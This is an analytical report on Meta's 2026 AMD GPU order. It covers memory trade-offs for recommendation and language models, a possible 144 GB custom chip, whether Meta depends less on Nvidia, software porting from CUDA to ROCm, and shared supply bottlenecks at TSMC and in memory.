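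The model reads very little of these tables at a time. For example, a table with a billion rows, each with 128 two-byte numbers, takes up 256 GB. If the model looks up 1,000 rows to choose posts for one person, it reads 256 kilobytes, or a millionth of the table. By comparison, a 200 GB language model may have to read all its weights for every token.

Ma and colleagues explained that Meta could keep much of the tables in the slow, cheap memory attached to Ariel's central processors, because the reads are small and scattered. The GPU then needs fast memory mainly for the dense part. This is a reason to use GPUs with less memory and to have more central processors relative to GPUs. Halving the silicon in each GPU while keeping the same number of central processors doubles the ratio of central processors to GPU silicon.

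Shorter memory stacks would also save money. Each stack has its own connection to the processor, so bandwidth depends mainly on the number of stacks, not their height. With half as many stacks, running at the same speed, the custom chip would have about 11.7 terabytes per second of bandwidth instead of 23.3, but only a third as many layers of memory. If the cost of memory is proportional to the number of layers, Meta would get 50% more bandwidth per dollar spent on memory.

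Meta's experience with the MI350X is evidence against this reasoning. That chip has 288 GB of memory, compared with the B200's 180 GB, and Zhang and colleagues treated the extra capacity as its main advantage for training recommendation models. They used it to process more examples at once and to store intermediate results that the chip would otherwise have had to recalculate. Together with better ways of dividing the work among GPUs, this made training 20% faster. They also used the memory for larger tables and longer histories of each user's activity, which made predictions more accurate. In a technical blog, AMD similarly advised developers to use its GPUs' large memory to keep tables close to the processor and reduce communication.

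A 144 GB chip would have half the memory of the MI350X that Meta already uses. This could still be consistent with the SemiAnalysis claim if Meta chose the design before its engineers learned how useful the extra memory was, or if it wants the chip mainly for running recommendation models. Running these models takes less memory than training them because there are fewer intermediate results to keep.

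Better connections between GPUs could also make up for some of the lost capacity. MI350X GPUs come in closely connected groups of eight, with 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. A Helios rack of 72 custom GPUs would have 10.4 terabytes. Meta could spread a large table over the whole rack, and each GPU could fetch rows from the others quickly.

Recommendation models are also becoming more like language models. Zhang and colleagues described recommendation models with much larger dense parts than earlier ones. One of Meta's designs, HSTU, applies attention, the central technique of language models, to hundreds of a user's past actions. As this trend continues, recommendation models will need more arithmetic and more fast memory, so a chip that Meta cut down for today's models could suit later ones less well.

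### What less memory would mean for language models

A 144 GB GPU could still run language models, but serving the largest ones would be more expensive. The table assumes a model with two trillion one-byte weights and racks of 72 GPUs. The last row shows the memory left for users' conversations if the rack holds one copy of the model.

| | Standard MI455X | Custom version, if it has 144 GB | Nvidia Rubin |
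|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs needed to store the model | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Memory per rack | 31.1 TB | 10.4 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Left for conversations | 29.1 TB | 8.4 TB | 18.7 TB |

A standard rack could keep about 3.5 times as many conversations open as the custom one. Some of this difference arises because the custom GPU is roughly half of a standard one. But even two custom GPUs would have only 288 GB of memory, compared with 432 GB for one standard GPU. The smaller memory would limit agents most, because their conversations are long.

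The custom chip's limitations would matter less for some of Meta's other language models, such as the one that identifies the subject of Instagram posts. A model like this may need to produce only a few words about each post, so most of its computation is spent processing the prompt, and it doesn't have to keep a long conversation in memory.

Less memory would also make the GPUs harder for Meta to move to other work or rent out. Ma and colleagues expected outside customers to have little interest in the custom version.

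### Assistants, feeds or general capacity

The evidence that Meta bought AMD chips to run assistants consists mainly of Zuckerberg's two comments and the earlier use of the MI300X for Llama. This shows that AMD GPUs have done this work, but it is weak evidence about the new order because the best of it is more than a year old and concerns a different chip and different models. If the custom GPU has 144 GB, running Muse's largest models on it would be an odd choice.

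The evidence for feeds and advertisements is more recent and comes from several well-placed sources. Janardhan, AMD's October release and the engineers' paper all describe Meta using AMD GPUs for recommendation models. Su's remark about the highest-volume workloads and the SemiAnalysis claim are consistent with this. Much of this evidence concerns training, so it is stronger evidence that AMD's chips serve Meta's existing business than that they mainly do inference. Meta's own MTIA chips also do ranking and recommendation, so AMD's chips would share this work with them.

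The record best fits the broadest reading, that Meta bought general capacity to use for whatever it needs. Meta has used AMD GPUs for inference and training, on both recommendation and language models. Janardhan used the phrase "across the board" to describe the same intention for the MI450. Ma and colleagues wrote that Zuckerberg had also ordered new systems to work for the entire business, but they thought the custom GPU broke that rule. If they are right about its memory, the first gigawatt will suit fewer uses than Janardhan suggested, though later generations could suit more.

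Zuckerberg's claim about inference can still be true, because ranking posts is also inference. In an invented example, Meta uses 55% of its AMD computing to run recommendation models, 30% to train them and 15% to run assistants. Inference then accounts for 70% of the total, but only 15% goes directly to anything like personal superintelligence. Better advertisements may help pay for Muse, but so may any other profitable part of Meta's business.

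Meta could settle most of the question by publishing how many hours its AMD GPUs spend running assistants, running recommendation models and training models, with separate figures for each generation of chip. A count of chips would be less useful, because some GPUs sit idle and Meta can move others between tasks. AMD or Meta could more easily settle the argument about the custom GPU by publishing its memory capacity and saying whether the first gigawatt also includes standard chips.

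## Whether Meta now depends less on Nvidia

By early December 2026, there was no public evidence that Meta's dependence on Nvidia had fallen. AMD had installed only the first racks of Meta's new order, and Meta had just announced that it would use more of Nvidia's chips and networking equipment. Nvidia's share of Meta's computing could fall from 2027 if AMD delivers what it plans. Even then, Meta would still need Nvidia for any work that its engineers can't move to other companies' chips.

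### How much AMD has delivered

Ordering AMD chips makes Meta less dependent on Nvidia only once Meta is using them. By late 2026, Meta's deals with AMD and Nvidia had reached different stages.

| | AMD's GPUs | Nvidia's GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Up to 6 GW | "Millions" in February (at least 2.8 GW); an unstated number more in October |
| Committed | 1 GW | Undisclosed |
| Delivered | Older GPUs and the first Helios racks | Undisclosed |
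| In use | Older GPUs in production; Helios under test | In production for years |

Lisa Su said on 23 July that Helios was in full production and that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). Meta already had early access. Engineers from both companies were testing the hardware, the software and how the parts worked together, according to an AMD text in 蕃新聞's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026). In August AMD listed Meta among the companies where Helios "is being deployed". The first regular shipments were still weeks away, so AMD was probably counting test systems as deployments.

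Dina reported that by 27 October Meta had installed its first Helios racks and was testing them, and that AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future". A week later, according to Kovar, Su told analysts that Meta and other lead customers had brought their first racks online quickly, and that customers were running "their latest models and workloads" on Helios. The next day 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑*, cited a Reuters report that Meta was testing initial systems. Su's statement and the Reuters report can both be true, since Meta can test a rack with a real model before any user depends on the results.

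It isn't clear whether these racks count towards the first gigawatt, which is meant to use the custom GPU that Meta had yet to deploy in October.

AMD's revenue forecast suggests that Meta will not have its first gigawatt by the end of 2026. AMD expected total revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion in the third, according to 박. The Next Platform estimates that the GPUs in one gigawatt cost $19.25 billion, so AMD could not supply a gigawatt in that quarter even if it sold nothing else. If the whole $3.6 billion increase came from Helios GPUs, they would amount to about 0.19 gigawatts, and Meta would have to share them with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle. The figure could be somewhat higher, because Helios may also be replacing sales of AMD's older GPUs.

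Su expected deliveries to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as HPE, Dell, Lenovo and other manufacturers began shipping racks. On 2 December HPE was still only "slated" to ship its version, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally*.

### Nvidia's October expansion

On 26 October, the day before AMD's statement about Helios, Nvidia announced that Meta "intends to expand" its use of Vera Rubin, which combines Rubin GPUs with Vera central processors. Meta also plans to use more Vera processors for agents. The companies gave no quantities, and Nvidia described an intention rather than an order, but Meta clearly plans to buy more from Nvidia.

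As part of the expansion, Meta will also use more of Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet products, which include switches and the chips that connect servers to them. It will also use BlueField-4 chips, which take over common networking, storage and security tasks, according to Deutscher. A data centre built around this equipment could still hold another company's GPUs, since Ethernet is an open standard. But Nvidia would earn money from the equipment whichever GPUs Meta used, and its own GPUs would probably be the easiest to add.

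Meta and Nvidia will also work on making Meta's Muse models faster and cheaper to train and run. This work may do more than the extra chips to keep Meta with Nvidia. Engineers who speed up a model on Nvidia's hardware usually rely on features of that hardware, so some of the gain disappears if Meta moves the model to another company's chips. AMD would then have to compete with Nvidia chips that train and run Muse at a lower cost than before.

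Meta and Nvidia are also considering joint work on OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents in isolation, and on Sentry, which monitors what agents do. Meta already uses its own tool, Sentinel, to supervise Muse. If Meta adopted Nvidia's tools as well, it would depend on Nvidia for part of its agents' security. In October, however, the companies had only agreed to consider working together.

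Nvidia wrote that Muse's models and agents "leverage NVIDIA's infrastructure". AMD made a similar claim only about its central processors. Although both companies were advertising their products, their statements suggest that Nvidia plays a larger role than AMD in the product Zuckerberg most closely identifies with personal superintelligence.

### Two meanings of "less dependent"

A company can become less dependent on a supplier by getting a smaller share of its chips from that supplier, or by becoming able to manage without it. In the invented example below, a company starts with 5 gigawatts of chips, nearly all from Nvidia, and then also buys from other suppliers.

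| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought during the year | | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Bought from Nvidia | | 1.6 GW (80%) | 2.4 GW (60%) |
| Total installed | 5 GW | 7 GW | 11 GW |
| Nvidia chips installed | 4.5 GW (90%) | 6.1 GW (87%) | 8.5 GW (77%) |

Nvidia's share of the company's purchases falls even though the company buys 50% more from it in the second year than in the first. Nvidia's share of installed chips falls more slowly because the older chips stay in use. If Meta's fleet is similar, its new orders could look well diversified a year or two before its installed chips do.

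If Nvidia delivered nothing in the second year, the company would be short 2.4 gigawatts, compared with 1.6 if the same thing had happened a year earlier. But it would still receive 1.6 gigawatts from other suppliers, up from 0.4. Whether that is enough depends on what those chips can do. If they can only run recommendation models, the company's language models would get no new chips, however low Nvidia's overall share is.

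Meta can do what Zuckerberg called "diversify our compute" just by changing the share of its computing power that comes from each supplier. The resilience that Meta also claims depends on being able to move work to another supplier's chips when one supplier fails.

### What Meta's spending shows

Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly double that of a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta could therefore have nearly doubled its purchases from Nvidia without changing Nvidia's share of that spending.

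In January, Meta forecast spending of up to $135 billion for the year. At Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 4.5 gigawatts of complete data centres. AMD's firm gigawatt would be about 22% of that. The 1.25 gigawatts a year that The Next Platform expects from 2027 would be about 28%, leaving 72% for Nvidia, Google and Meta's own chips. AMD's share would be higher if Meta spends much of the money on other things, and lower if Meta's spending keeps growing. Either way, AMD could become an important supplier while Nvidia remained the largest.

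Meta's total costs are a worse guide to its chip purchases. They rose 68% in the third quarter, to $51.6 billion (Meta, 2026), but an $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all US states reduced profits in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit* (2026). Companies also spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, so a large purchase raises reported costs only gradually.

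Meta does not publish how many of its chips come from each supplier, so Nvidia's share of the announced orders can only be estimated within a very wide range. Nvidia's minimum of 2.8 gigawatts is 74% of the combined total if AMD supplies only its one firm gigawatt, but 32% if AMD supplies all six. Nvidia's share is probably higher in both cases, because "millions" of GPUs may mean far more than two million, and the October expansion would add to them. These percentages also exclude the chips Meta installed before 2026, many of which came from Nvidia.

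### Moving work from Nvidia's chips to AMD's

A model written in PyTorch is mostly a series of standard operations. PyTorch passes each operation to Nvidia's CUDA software on an Nvidia GPU, or to AMD's ROCm software on an AMD GPU. AMD's version of PyTorch keeps the device name "cuda", so many existing programs run without editing. If a model uses only standard operations, getting it to run on AMD's chips can be quick.

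Getting a model to run fast on AMD's chips is harder than getting it to run at all. Large models depend on kernels, the programs that do their calculations on the GPU, and engineers often write these for one type of chip. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's Instinct GPUs up to the MI350 generation use groups of 64. A kernel that assumes groups of 32 may waste half of each AMD group or give wrong answers until somebody rewrites it. The chips also differ in how much data they can keep close to the arithmetic units, so the best way to divide a calculation on one may be slow on the other.

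Triton, a programming language for kernels, avoids some of the rewriting because its compiler can produce instructions for either company's GPUs, but engineers often still have to tune the result. 杨 reported that AMD and Meta have been improving PyTorch, Triton and ROCm together while training recommendation models on the MI350X, and that AMD said other developers would be able to use the results.

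Engineers also have to check that a model still gives equally good answers after moving to a different chip, because two chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. These differences are usually harmless when a finished model answers a question, but they can build up over many steps during training. So moving a model for inference is generally easier than moving a training run that has already started.

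Zhang and colleagues found that over 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by resources, are compatible with AMD's GPUs. This is the best public evidence on Meta's progress. It implies that up to 40% would need more engineering to run on them, and Meta did not publish which ones. If they include the largest Muse models, Meta still depends on other chips for its most prominent product.

Su estimated that over 95% of the software work for Meta's GPU would help other customers. That figure doesn't measure how much work it takes to move a model from Nvidia to AMD. The shared work helps Meta indirectly, because software that serves many customers gets more testing, and Meta benefits when another company finds a fault.

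AI may be making it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to AMD's. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at AMD's July event that the company's model, Claude, had set up AMD's AI servers on its own over a weekend, according to The Straits Times. Brown had reason to praise AMD's products, because Anthropic had just agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of its chips and to accept an investment of up to $5 billion. Setting up servers is also easier than matching the speed of kernels that Nvidia's specialists have tuned for years. But Meta already uses AI agents to write kernels, and as those agents improve, CUDA protects Nvidia less.

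Meta is short of computing power, so its AMD chips will probably be busy when an Nvidia delivery is late, even if its software can run equally well on either company's chips. Meta could then move its most important models to AMD's GPUs and postpone other work. Having that choice would be useful, but Meta would still be short of chips.

### Bottlenecks that both companies share

Nvidia and AMD both depend on TSMC, which makes the Venice processors in Helios racks as well as the GPUs, The Straits Times reported.

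A shared supplier greatly reduces the protection that two chip companies provide. With unrelated 20% risks of a late delivery, both would be late only 4% of the time. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance, c, of a shortage that delays both, and that each company also has an 11% chance, s, of being late for reasons of its own. Each still has a total risk of about 20%, but:

chance that both are late = c + (1 − c) × s² = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11² ≈ 11%

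Buying from two companies still almost halves the risk of getting no chips that year. But most of the remaining risk comes from a shortage at TSMC that would affect both, so adding a third supplier that also relies on TSMC would barely reduce it.

Memory is the other main bottleneck. Each MI455X needs 12 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to AMD. A gigawatt of these chips would need about 3.5 million stacks if it contains 294,000 GPUs, or 6.6 million if it contains 550,000, The Next Platform's figure. AMD's standard chip is attractive for inference because it has so much memory, but this also makes it more vulnerable than Nvidia's Rubin to a memory shortage.

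Meta's custom GPU could reverse this. If it has 144 GB of memory, as Ma and colleagues claim, it needs only half as much as Rubin. That would make it a better hedge against a memory shortage, and perhaps AMD could more easily deliver it in quantity.

Memory was already expensive in late 2026. Kovar reported that Su told analysts higher prices for memory and other components had slowed PC sales, and that AMD was planning for the number of PCs sold to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. PCs and AI accelerators use different kinds of memory, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of both and have to divide their factory capacity between the two.

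Electricity and buildings also limit every supplier. A late power connection at one of Meta's data centres would delay Nvidia's racks as much as AMD's.

### Doubts about AMD's deliveries

Supply bottlenecks were among the main topics on AMD's November earnings call, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). One analyst asked whether AMD could sell more if it could get more components. Su replied that AMD was working with its suppliers to secure enough wafers, packaging, memory and other parts, and saw a good opportunity to increase supply. Her answer is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee more supply, and Nvidia is trying to secure many of the same parts.

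Another question was whether AMD's customers would have the money and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts they plan to install in 2027. Su answered that AMD had planned the expansion with them, so "we know where the GPUs are going", down to the data centre, Kovar reported. Her answer addresses land and power better than it addresses money. Money is probably the smaller worry for Meta, since investors asked for about five times as many ordinary shares as it offered in October.

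Meta will also have to compete with AMD's other customers for those 3 gigawatts. OpenAI expects to use Helios "at massive scale" from the end of 2026 and to accelerate through 2027, while Anthropic is due to start buying up to 2 gigawatts in the first half of 2027, according to The Straits Times. If each took a gigawatt, Meta would have to share the third with Microsoft, Oracle and all the other customers, and might not get its full first gigawatt until 2028. Meta's firm contract should give it some priority, but OpenAI also has a large agreement.

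AMD began volume shipments of the MI455X in the third quarter, as promised, which counts in its favour. Investors also seemed reassured by the November call, at which Su forecast revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027. AMD's shares rose about 8% in after-hours trading, 박 reported. But shipping the first racks on time is much easier than shipping thousands, and Helios is a new design. Doubts about volume will remain until Meta has a large number of racks in regular use.

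### Figures that would settle the question

The simplest way to tell whether Nvidia's share of Meta's accelerators has fallen would be to compare the gigawatts in use from each supplier at the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027.

To judge its resilience, Meta would need to break down those gigawatts by type of work. It would also need to estimate how much of its Nvidia work it could move to other chips within, say, three months, and how much speed it would lose. Meta's engineers may well have such an estimate, but the company has little reason to publish it while negotiating with all its suppliers.

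Outsiders are more likely to learn about AMD's deliveries from the warrant. If AMD reports that the first batch of Meta's warrant shares has vested, that will mean it has shipped the first gigawatt. A delay in vesting would be harder to interpret, because vesting also depends on AMD's share price. Vesting doesn't require the chips to be in use, so some of the racks could still be waiting for electricity. Nvidia has not published comparable delivery figures for Meta, so outsiders who knew how much AMD had shipped still might not know whether Nvidia's share of Meta's chips had fallen.
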